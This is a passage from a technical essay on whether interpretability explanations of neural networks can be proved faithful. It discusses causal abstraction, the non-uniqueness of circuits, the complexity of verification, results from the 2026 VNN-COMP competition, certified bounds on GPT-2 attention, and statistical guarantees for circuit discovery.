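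In the discussion of that example, one of the developers of causal scrubbing replied that the method can distinguish two sorting algorithms if the explanation breaks sorting into several steps instead of treating it as one. The developer also suggested treating the method as a way to derive a demanding prediction from an explanation. If the prediction fails, that is evidence against the explanation, but a successful prediction doesn't prove the explanation because a false one can also predict correctly.

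A defender of causal abstraction can reply that the criticism applies to the accuracy score, not to the theory, which does require the intermediate values to match. Interchange interventions can also put the network in states that the axioms never cover. For example, the swap above sets both hidden neurons in network A to 0.5, which no single input does.

Such combinations matter when a network computes the same thing twice. Suppose two neurons hold the same positive number and the output is the larger of them. An explanation that says both are always 0 passes the replaceability conditions if we replace only one neuron at a time, because the other still supplies the right value. Replacing both at once changes the output to 0, which reveals the error. Palumbo and colleagues recognise this problem and sketch an axiom for simultaneous replacements, but say that nobody can yet check it efficiently.

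The axioms themselves rule out the substitution of x for 1/x only if the maps are restricted. If α has to be linear, it can't turn 1/x into x for more than two values of x, so prefix equivalence fails. If α can be any function, it can compute the reciprocal itself, and the explanation satisfies all four axioms.

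## If several explanations pass the same test, which one has been proved?

For inputs from −1 to 1, the explanation "it adds the positive and negative parts of x" fits network A neuron by neuron but not network B, whose right hidden neuron equals x + 1 instead of the negative part n. Yet B's two neurons contain n between them. If h₁ is the left neuron and h₂ the right one, then

h₁ − h₂ + 1 = ReLU(x) − (x + 1) + 1 = ReLU(x) − x = n.

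A correspondence map that can combine neurons can therefore read the positive part p from h₁ and compute n as h₁ − h₂ + 1. The explanation then matches B exactly and passes the swap that revealed a mismatch in the previous section. To set n to 0.5 while keeping p at 0.5, we now set h₂ to p − n + 1 = 1. B then outputs 2(0.5) − 1 + 1 = 1, as predicted.

The same freedom lets an explanation of B fit A. "It doubles the positive part of x and subtracts x" describes B neuron by neuron, but it also fits A, because h₁ − h₂ equals x there. If the map can be any function, even "it squares x and takes the square root" passes for both networks. Neither network squares anything, but the hidden neurons in each determine x, so the map itself can compute x².

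The table shows which networks each explanation fits, depending on the maps allowed.

| Explanation | One neuron per quantity, rescaled or shifted | Linear combinations of neurons | Any function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the positive and negative parts of x | A | A and B | A and B |
| Doubles the positive part and subtracts x | B | A and B | A and B |
| Squares x and takes the square root | neither | neither | A and B |

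Every match in the table is provable. Someone has to choose the column before the proof starts, and that choice decides which explanations pass.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations can pass the usual tests. They trained networks to compute exclusive or (XOR). Each network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons and one output, which is small enough for an almost exhaustive search.

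One search started with circuits: it ran every part of the network on its own, kept the parts that made no errors, and looked for ways to interpret each of their neurons as a logic gate. An interpretation is consistent if every gate meets the component-equivalence condition from the previous section when activations are translated into 0 or 1. The other search started with formulas for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that could hold a formula's intermediate results, so that every interchange intervention had the predicted effect.

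| What passed | One network | Another of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits without errors | 85 | 59 |
| Consistent interpretations of those circuits | about 45,500 | 114,230 |
| Formulas that passed every intervention | 2 of the 2 tested | 4 of 56 |

In the first network, the two formulas matched in 159 different ways. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, even though the search skipped the densest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, the researchers found 3,209 error-free circuits in the last few layers alone.

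Some of these explanations barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and two of them differ only in whether a certain neuron computes "NAND or NOR" or just "NAND". NAND is true unless both inputs are 1, and NOR is true only if both are 0. NAND is therefore true whenever NOR is, so the two descriptions agree on every input.

Other differences matter more. That same neuron's values fall into three groups, which the interpretation has to divide into two. With the cut at 0.777, the neuron computes NAND. With the cut at 0.987, it computes XOR, which means it already holds the final answer one layer before the output. Both interpretations are consistent, so a proof of consistency can't show where in the network the answer first appears.

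### What unrestricted maps can do

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of the square-root example. If the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, then every algorithm for a task passes every interchange intervention on every network that performs the task. The theorem has four further conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
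- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, these conditions let the map work as a lookup table. The network only has to produce different activations for different inputs, so that the map can identify the input and supply whatever the algorithm would have computed from it. After a swap, the map can supply an activation that makes the rest of the network give the predicted answer.

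Sutter and colleagues then tried to find such maps in practice. In one task, a network is given two pairs of items and must answer yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm compares the items in each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the third layer of a small trained network much less well than the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, which were themselves small neural networks, it fitted every layer almost perfectly. On untrained networks with random weights, the most complex maps still reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80%.

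The result was even clearer for language models, which Sutter and colleagues tested on sentences like the earlier one about Anna and Tom. The algorithm uses the order of the names to pick the right one. Non-linear maps gave it perfect accuracy on untrained models of every size, although these models can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the network performs the task. The map probably supplied the missing ability, since the researchers trained it to make the model's answers agree with the algorithm's.

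Such a map exists in theory, but a researcher may not be able to find it. For the task with pairs, an algorithm that copies the first item and then does everything else in one step stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps being too small. In another test, a map they fitted on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names.

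### Does a network have one true explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that if an explanation predicts a network's activations at every layer and holds up under interventions, it probably roughly matches the network's "ur-explanation". This is their term for the idealised account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it learned. They rely on the No Miracles argument from the philosophy of science, which says that a theory that keeps making accurate new predictions is probably close to the truth, because otherwise its success would be a miracle. They apply it first to the network, whose success on new inputs suggests that it has captured real structure in the world. They then apply it to the researcher's explanation, whose success would be a remarkable coincidence if it did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

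This argument is convincing only if success would otherwise be surprising, and a sufficiently flexible map guarantees success. With linear maps, both descriptions of network B succeed because each is an algebraic rearrangement of the other, so their success can't show which one is privileged. The argument is therefore better evidence that a network has some structure to find than that only one description of it is correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation for a particular person depends on that person's concepts and purposes. They claim uniqueness for the target of explanation, which can be described in many ways.

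Others see no problem in having several explanations. The Clock and Chinese remainder descriptions of modular addition can both be true of one network, because the second is more abstract. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept any explanation that lets them do so. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, but point out that the explanations they counted answer the same question at the same level of detail. Two conflicting claims about which neuron first holds the answer can't both be right in the ordinary sense.

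Circuits that look different can be the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues ran an automated search for circuits in five language models, using a task in which the model repeats a sequence it has already seen. They varied only how common the words were and found 75 circuits that looked different. Circuits found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, they trained six small models to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. The variety in the 75 circuits therefore seems to come from the search, which has to choose among connections that can replace one another.

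### When two explanations count as one

Proving two explanations is harmless if they are equivalent. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. If linear maps can be used to read quantities from the network, "adds the positive and negative parts" (p + n) and "doubles the positive part and subtracts x" (2p − x) are equivalent. Because x = p − n, any network from which a linear map can recover p and n also yields 2p and x, and vice versa. If each quantity has to come from a single neuron, the two explanations are not equivalent, because A implements only the first and B only the second. So we can't determine which explanations are equivalent either until we specify which maps are allowed.

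The criterion also has two trivial cases, and useful explanations lie somewhere between them. In the first, a circuit is its own explanation, under the map that leaves everything unchanged. This explanation is perfectly accurate but simplifies nothing, and no circuit with different internal values implements it. In the second, the explanation consists only of the network's output. If any map is allowed, every circuit that produces that output implements this explanation.

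The paper also describes an experimental test, called Congruity, that compares two networks without requiring a known explanation of either. The test makes variants of each network by changing components outside the relevant circuit, which should leave the explanation intact. It then checks whether a network's activations are more similar to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. The score is 1 if the variant is closer about half the time, as expected when both networks have the same explanation, and 0 if the variant is always closer.

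The researchers tried this on transformers they built to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of networks with the same design scored high, pairs with different sorting designs averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched a sorting design with a counting design averaged 0.01. But Congruity measures resemblance by how well a linear function can turn one network's activations into the other's. If this function can include a constant, A and B resemble each other perfectly for inputs from −1 to 1. The test therefore assumes that linear differences don't matter.

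### Restricting the maps

Philosophers met this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if any mapping from physical states to computational states is allowed, almost any object performs almost any computation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) treats the theorem by Sutter and colleagues as a stronger form of this argument.

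Geiger and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the task about two pairs. Suppose a program compares the items in the first pair and separately computes the final answer from all four items in one step. It never compares the items in the second pair on their own. But the first comparison and the final answer together determine what the second comparison would be, so a suitable map can recover it. With that map, the program implements the algorithm that makes both comparisons. Geiger and colleagues accept this as an implementation because a researcher can use it to control the program, but they deny that every true claim of this kind is a good explanation.

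Linear maps are the most common restriction, partly because each layer starts by computing weighted sums and can easily use information stored in linear form. Requiring one neuron per quantity is often too strict. In a network trained on the task with pairs, researchers could not find the algorithm in sets of individual neurons, but they found it after rotating the space of activations, a linear operation. However, some small networks trained to repeat sequences store them in a way that no linear map can recover.

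Another option is to require each quantity to have its own block of neurons, with no overlap. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) determined exactly which changes of coordinates preserve every explanation of this form. The permitted changes rewrite the values within each block without losing information, and may then rearrange the coordinates. One change that isn't permitted replaces two bits (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₂), where ⊕ is XOR. This loses no information, but recovering x₁ now requires both coordinates. The intervention "set x₁ to 0" becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", which doesn't set either coordinate to a fixed value.

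In network B, with linear maps, p requires the left neuron and n requires both, so p and n can't be assigned to separate blocks. The explanation again fits A but not B. This result depends on treating the two neurons as separate blocks. If they form one block, both networks have a single quantity with two parts. Zaghw and colleagues take the division into blocks as given.

A preference for simplicity would also help with A and B, because each network has one explanation in the table that needs only one neuron per quantity. But a simpler map can make the explanation more complicated, and someone has to decide how to weigh the two. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to do this, and point out that researchers who trained classifiers to find information in activations never settled a similar debate. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can decide between explanations,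 and ask whether it would be reasonable to reject a completely different explanation because it uses one more neuron.

Geiger and colleagues put more weight on generalisation. A good explanation should predict what the network does in situations that weren't used to find it. The failure on new names shows that such a test can expose a map that has merely memorised its data. For proofs, this suggests fixing the map using one set of inputs, then verifying it on a larger set. A lookup table would have no entries for the additional inputs. This makes an accidental match less likely, but it doesn't help with A and B, whose linear maps are exact on the whole range.

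### What the quantities mean

Even with the maps fixed, a proof establishes only that the network computes a certain quantity, not that the quantity stands for a wheel or for deception. For inputs from 0 to 1, the left neuron of network A equals x, the absolute value of x and the positive part of x, so a proof over this range supports all three names equally well. Including negative inputs leaves only the positive part, but a proof about images or text will usually leave out some inputs for which two plausible names imply different values.

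To prove that a neuron detects wheels, someone first has to define "contains a wheel" for every image in the set, and nobody has a formula for that. People could label a finite number of images, or train a second network to label them, but the proof would show only that the neuron matches those labels or that network. Deception is harder to define. A definition would probably have to mention what the network represents as true and what it is trying to make the reader believe, and each of these needs its own definition and map.

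Harding proposed three conditions in 2023 for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use these conditions, as do Geiger and colleagues. Once the property has a formal definition, a verifier could check versions of the first two conditions.

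Requiring an explanation to match a network exactly makes it hard to say that the network made a mistake. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that judges whether two items match but treats one mismatched pair as a match. The explanation "it checks whether the items match" fails on that pair, while "it checks whether the items match, but counts this pair as a match" passes. Under the second explanation, however, the network made no mistake, because it correctly computed a slightly different relation. Saying that the network got the pair wrong requires preferring the simpler explanation even though it is less accurate. Allowing some error in the test would let the simpler explanation pass too, but would not give a reason to prefer it.

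### From consistency to faithfulness

A proof of faithfulness has to cover the explanation's intermediate values as well as its outputs, both in ordinary runs and after interventions. A verifier can in principle produce such a proof once the map between the explanation's variables and the network's internal states is fixed.

The proof also needs premises that people have to defend. One is that the permitted maps reflect how the network stores and uses information. For linear maps, the evidence comes partly from the structure of the layers and partly from experiments on trained networks. A permitted map should also be unable to carry out the step that the explanation attributes to the network. A linear map can't compute a square or a ReLU, so if it recovers such a quantity exactly, the network must have computed the non-linear part. Another premise is that the explanation divides the network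 into the right parts at the right level of detail. If the explanation uses words such as "wheel", its definitions have to capture what people mean by them.

A proof under these premises would show that the explanation is faithful, but not that it is the only faithful one. That requires a separate theorem that every passing explanation in some stated class is equivalent to the one already proved. If the class is finite, a verifier could test its members one by one. In the table of three explanations, with one neuron per quantity, this would succeed for both A and B. In the search by Méloux and colleagues, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one way of matching a formula to their neurons.

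## How large a network can these proofs reach?

The networks in the circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues had between 8 and 72 components. Verifiers have handled far larger networks, but the number of parameters (weights and constants) is a poor guide to what they can prove. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the field's annual contest, the verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. It proved only 61.5% of the properties for two classifiers with fewer than 77,000 parameters each.

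The size of network these proofs can reach depends on how many neurons can change state, how large the input region is, which operations the network uses, and what kind of property the verifier has to prove. The large classifier uses convolutions, ReLU and max pooling, and some of its properties let only one pixel vary, whereas the small classifiers are transformers whose properties let every pixel vary.

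### Why ReLU verification is NP-complete

Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check. Here the solution is a counterexample's activation pattern. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is linear, so a solver can quickly tell whether some input with that pattern violates the property.

A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in the class can be translated into it. It is enough to translate one problem that is already known to be NP-complete, such as 3-SAT, which resembles the 2-SAT task described earlier but has three statements per clause. Take the clause "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃" and let

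s = x₁ + x₂ + (1 − x₃).

If every variable is 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons over all clauses, so it reaches 1 only if the whole formula is true. The inputs of a network can also be fractions, so a second output adds up

ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1/2)

over all variables. Between 0 and 1, this expression is zero only at the two ends. A verifier that can decide whether any input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0 has therefore solved the 3-SAT formula.

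Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no sound and complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network. This is a worst-case limit, so a verifier may still be fast on some networks. The 2026 contest included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and four verifiers solved all of them. Incomplete verifiers avoid the limit because they can return "unknown".

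The theorem also doesn't imply that bigger networks are harder to verify. A verifier has to consider separate cases only for unstable neurons. Another benchmark in the contest uses ReluSplitter, a program that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable neurons. The property stays the same but becomes harder to prove, as with networks A and B.

### Searching for explanations is harder

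Proving robustness means answering one verification question. Finding a minimal set of input features can mean answering one for every feature. Finding a circuit means searching among subsets of components, and even 34 components have about 17 billion subsets.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyzed how hard it is to find circuits in fully connected ReLU networks. Finding the smallest circuit that preserves the output is intractable in the worst case, even for a single input, where checking each candidate takes only one run. Finding the smallest set of components whose removal changes the output is intractable too. Accepting an approximately smallest circuit doesn't generally make the search tractable. If the circuit has to work on every input in a region, each candidate also needs its own verification.

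Some less ambitious searches are easy, such as finding a quasi-minimal circuit, which has at least one component that can't be removed without making the circuit fail. An empty circuit fails and the whole network works, so if components are added one at a time in a fixed order, at least one addition must turn a failing circuit into a working one. Binary search finds such an addition in about log₂(n) tests for n components, or seven tests for 72 components. The resulting circuit may still contain many components that do nothing.

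### What verifiers solved in 2026

In the contest, each team chose among rented machines that cost the same, and most picked one with a single 24 GB graphics processor (GPU). Time limits ranged from seconds to many minutes per property. Teams earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect answer.

α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. Vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%, and no other tool solved more than 61%. α,β-CROWN had also won the previous year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 94% needs some context. It includes 1,182 counterexamples as well as 1,982 proofs, and almost a third of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters.

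| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG16, for photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
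| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

For the last three rows, the benchmark's designers removed images on which a basic method already succeeds, so the shares would be higher on ordinary images. The lattice networks are easier to verify than their size suggests because most of their weights are zero.

Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems. But the benchmark's designers had also removed the images for which they could find counterexamples, so a program that always answered "proved" might get the same score. ACT incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks, NeuralSAT incurred 94, and even α,β-CROWN incurred one. A program can have bugs even when the verification method it implements is sound. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that other programs can check.

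### Large networks in small regions

The vision-transformer problems let each colour value in a photograph change by up to 1/255, which is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file and too small to see. A second photograph of the same object from a slightly different angle would almost certainly fall outside this range.

Limiting a proof to a small region of inputs also makes large networks manageable. If the input barely changes, most neurons keep the same state, and the network behaves almost like a single linear formula. In the extreme case, no neuron switches and the proof covers only one of an enormous number of linear pieces, so the explanation could be false on the next piece.

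Verifiers can cover the whole input range of a network that has few inputs. One benchmark in the contest concerns safety certificates for control systems with two to six inputs, and the properties must hold throughout the permitted range. Three tools solved all 12 problems, but the networks had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

Another approach is to describe images with a few numbers. In one benchmark, whose networks have up to 68 million parameters, a first network takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings and generates an image of a road scene. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Verifiers treat the two as a single network with five inputs, and the verifier α,β-CROWN solved 20 of the 21 problems. A proof over a range of these inputs can cover visibly different images, but only images that the first network can generate, and the benchmark keeps all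 five inputs within small ranges.

### Why transformers are harder

Attention heads multiply two quantities, q and k, that both depend on the input. A ReLU bends at one point, but the product qk forms a curved, saddle-shaped surface. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, two flat upper bounds are valid:

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The second bound gives exactly −1, but the first gives 3. The two results swap at q = −1 and k = 1. The standard method always uses the first bound, even when the second is tighter.

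Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two bounds by taking the smaller one. If the bounds are a and b, the smaller one equals a − ReLU(a − b), so a verifier can use the adjustable lines it already has for ReLU. This improved precision on most of 1,400 tasks with ten small transformers that classify sentences as positive or negative. Some error remains, since at q = k = 0 both bounds give 1 while the product is 0. An attention score in the language model GPT-2 adds up 64 such products, so the errors can add up too.

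The scores then become attention weights that add up to 1, but bounding each weight separately with an interval ignores this constraint. Suppose three weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Based on the intervals alone, the first two could both be 0.5, so a verifier can't prove that the first is larger. But since the weights add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.5 and the third at least 0.2, the second is at most 0.3. The first is therefore larger than the second by at least 0.2.

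Layer normalisation causes a similar problem. For each token (a word or part of a word), it subtracts the mean of the activations and divides by their standard deviation. If the numerator lies between 1 and 2 and the standard deviation between 0.5 and 1, intervals allow any result from 1 to 4, even though both depend on the same activations and may rise together. The vision transformers in the contest avoid this because their designers replaced layer normalisation with a kind that uses fixed numbers after training. The designers also limited the networks to two or three layers.

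### Proofs about GPT-2

The largest transformers with results of this kind are two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to certify that an attention head keeps giving the most weight to the same token when the input changes slightly. They also tested whether the model's next-token prediction stays the same. The "upper limit" in the table is the share of cases in which attacks found no change.

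| Model and claim | ε | Certified | Upper limit | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 s |
| Small, attention in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 s |
| Medium, attention in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 2,700 s |
| Small, next token among the 20 likeliest | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 s |
| Small, next token among all tokens | 0.002 | 40% | not reported | not reported |

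Only the result in the first row is strictly a proof. For the other rows, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation around the original input and adds an allowance for the error. The researchers estimated this allowance from samples and multiplied it by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 tests, but samples can miss the worst case. A version of the method with a fully proved allowance gives looser bounds.

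The regions are extremely small. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and ε limits how far each number can move. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an ε of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest replacement token. The original sentence is therefore the only real text in the region.

The results can still help test an explanation. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2's first layer "duplicate-token heads", meaning that they attend to the earlier copy of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. At ε = 0.0005, one head's main target was provably stable in all 60 sentences, but the other's was stable in only one. At ε = 0.002, neither head's main target was provably stable in any sentence. Even without any change, the second head attended mainly to the expected token in only 36 sentences, so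 the label describes the first head much better.

Kimi K2, an open-weight language model released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 2,800 times as many as the larger GPT-2 model. This ratio understates how far the proofs are from covering Kimi K2, because the results for the larger GPT-2 model concern attention in its second layer, not its answers.

### Rounding

Most of these proofs ignore the rounding that happens when a computer runs the network. The verifier's own calculations involve rounding too. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds account for the verifier's rounding on CPUs, but they make no such claim for GPUs.

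Rounding also complicates the contest. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the stated conditions, so one verifier could correctly prove a property while another got credit for refuting it. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the conditions exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output meets the conditions only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample does not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these rules make borderline cases reproducible but do not settle which answer is right.

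One remedy is to prove that the property holds by a margin. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding can change a weighted sum of 4,096 terms by about 4,096 × 2^−24, or 0.00024, times the sum of the terms' absolute values. If the proved margin at the output exceeds the largest error that all such roundings can cause together, the property also holds when a computer runs the network. The required margin grows with depth because later layers can magnify earlier errors.

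Language models often run in 16-bit formats, where the problem is much worse. In one common format, bfloat16, rounding a number just above 0.5 can shift it by almost 0.002, which is as large as the biggest change to any input number in the GPT-2 experiments.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. Certified training, which includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective, is the usual method. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

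| Network and ε | Accuracy | Proved correct and robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider, 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wider, 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Good conventional classifiers correctly classify well over 90% of these images, so getting the guarantees means losing a lot of accuracy. At 2/255, the wider network is slightly more accurate, but the verifier leaves more than twice as many images undecided.

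Certified training affects more than accuracy. Banerjee and colleagues found that networks with certified training depended on different parts of an image from those with standard training. If a company deploys the verifiable network, users need proofs about that network. But if researchers train a verifiable substitute to explain a network already in use, their proofs describe the substitute rather than the network in use.

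A similar problem affects *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), which makes a GPT-2 circuit checkable by replacing parts of it with short programs. The programs must agree exactly with the parts they replace on a stated set of inputs, which is a stronger requirement than similar accuracy, but nothing guarantees that they agree on other inputs.

In theory, one network can imitate another's outputs as closely as desired and be easy to verify with intervals alone. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theorems to roughly this effect, which generalise the universal approximation property of neural networks to verification with intervals. Network A is such an imitation of B. But the known construction probably grows exponentially, and the imitation still has different internal steps from the original.

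### The case for optimism

Verifiers have improved a lot. Some ACAS Xu properties originally took days to check, and checks on others never finished. In a 2026 contest, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds each. The contest also included a deliberately simple tool that searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits a problem into cases. It proved 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982, so the more advanced methods matter.

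AI may speed up this work. Two researchers used the coding tool Claude Code to build Vibecheck in two months. It came second and received no penalties for wrong answers.

Memory is another limit that engineers can raise. Standard verifiers must fit the weights and the bound coefficients on one GPU. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from large-model training to spread both across several GPUs.

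More hardware helps with network size but much less with the other limits. In the worst case, each additional unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so a thousand times as much computing power lets a proof split only about ten more neurons. Extra memory doesn't tighten the bounds on attention. In the second layer of GPT-2, the gap between what the method certified and the upper limit set by attacks was 30 percentage points for the small model and 50 for the medium one, even though the medium model's region was half as wide.

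Researchers could instead verify one part of a network at a time. Verifying a single layer or attention head may be feasible even in a very large model, and many explanations concern only such a part. But computing the full range of activations that earlier layers can pass to that part again produces loose bounds. Choosing a small region around observed activations makes the proof easier, but the proof then covers only inputs in that region. To explain the whole model, researchers would also have to prove that each part's inputs stay in its chosen region, then combine the proofs. The worst-case errors of the parts could compound.

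## What can be established when a proof is out of reach?

If the worst-case errors of a network's parts compound, a proof about a whole language model may stay out of reach however much computing power the verifier has. Researchers have therefore developed weaker guarantees, some of which already apply to networks the size of GPT-2. Several come with theorems about how stable an explanation is or how well it does on average, but none of these theorems shows that an explanation matches the network on every input.

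### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Researchers usually search for a circuit with a set of examples, such as photographs of dogs. If replacing a few photographs changes the circuit, it may reflect those photographs more than the way the network recognises dogs. *Certified Circuits* describes a procedure that makes any search method more stable:

1. Create 1,000 random subsets of the examples, leaving out each image with probability 0.6.
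2. Run the search on every subset.
3. Keep a component if the search picks it in more than 95% of the subsets, and reject it if the search leaves it out in more than 95%. Otherwise abstain, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

The theorem is about what happens to these votes when someone edits the example set by adding, removing or replacing an image. A subset leaves out the edited image with probability 0.6, and then the edit makes no difference. One edit can therefore change at most 40% of the votes, so a component with more than 95% keeps more than 55%, which is still a majority. The majority survives r edits if

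0.6^r ≥ 1.5 − 0.95 = 0.55.

The experiments guarantee stability under one edit, but not two. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because 1,000 subsets give only an estimate of the true share of votes. A guarantee for five edits would require each subset to leave out about 89% of the images.

The paper also states that the circuit as a whole stays the same, but this doesn't follow from its argument. A component whose share falls from 96% to 56% still has a majority but misses the 95% threshold. The procedure would then abstain on the edited examples, and the component would drop out of the circuit.

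The main experiments used the image classifier ResNet-101 and 100 classes from the ImageNet dataset. The researchers built a circuit for each class, set everything outside it to zero and measured how often the circuit alone classified images correctly. They also tested the circuits on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that networks tend to misclassify. The table gives results for the best of three search methods, with each circuit at its most accurate size.

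| | ImageNet, circuit's own class | ImageNet, other classes | ImageNet-A, circuit's own class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 81% | 83% | 9% |
| Ordinary circuits | 86% | 67% | 62% |
| Certified circuits | 96% | 1% | 94% |

The certified circuits contained 34% of the network's channels, compared with 70% for the ordinary circuits on ImageNet and 40% on ImageNet-A. The later conference version of *Certified Circuits* adds vision transformers and GPT-2, and reports circuits with up to 80% fewer components.

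The researchers take these results as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept better. But the circuit is right on 94% of these photographs and the network on only 9%, so the circuit does not reproduce the network's outputs and can't explain why the network fails on them. The researchers also see the circuit's low score on other classes as a sign that it isolates one class, but a circuit that answered "dog" to every image would get 100% on dogs and 0% on everything else.

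Stability alone is easy to achieve. A search that always chose the left neuron of network B, whatever the examples, would get a perfect vote, even though that neuron alone does not reproduce B's output. The circuit proofs of Hadad and colleagues give a different kind of guarantee, because they hold the circuit fixed and vary the input.

### Error bars for interventions

Researchers who test an explanation by swapping or patching activations often report a single score from a few thousand trials. They may have stopped when the score looked good, or searched for failures along the way. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a way to attach valid error bars to such scores. The evaluator must declare a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the theorem applies to the average score over those two distributions.

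If the evaluator fixes the number of trials n in advance, a standard result applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured average differs from the true one by at most

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For 1,000 trials and 95% confidence, this is about 0.043. The formula is no longer valid if the evaluator keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because each check is another chance for them to look good by luck. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which give an interval after every trial. With 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average, so the evaluator can stop at any time.

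The more efficient version tests whether the true average could be m through a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The method rules out every m for which the money reaches 20. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values, and in the experiments this version usually needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials than a simpler one.

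The evaluator may also test interventions with suspected failures more often. To keep the average correct, the method multiplies each score by the intervention's probability under the declared distribution and divides by the probability with which the evaluator chose that intervention.

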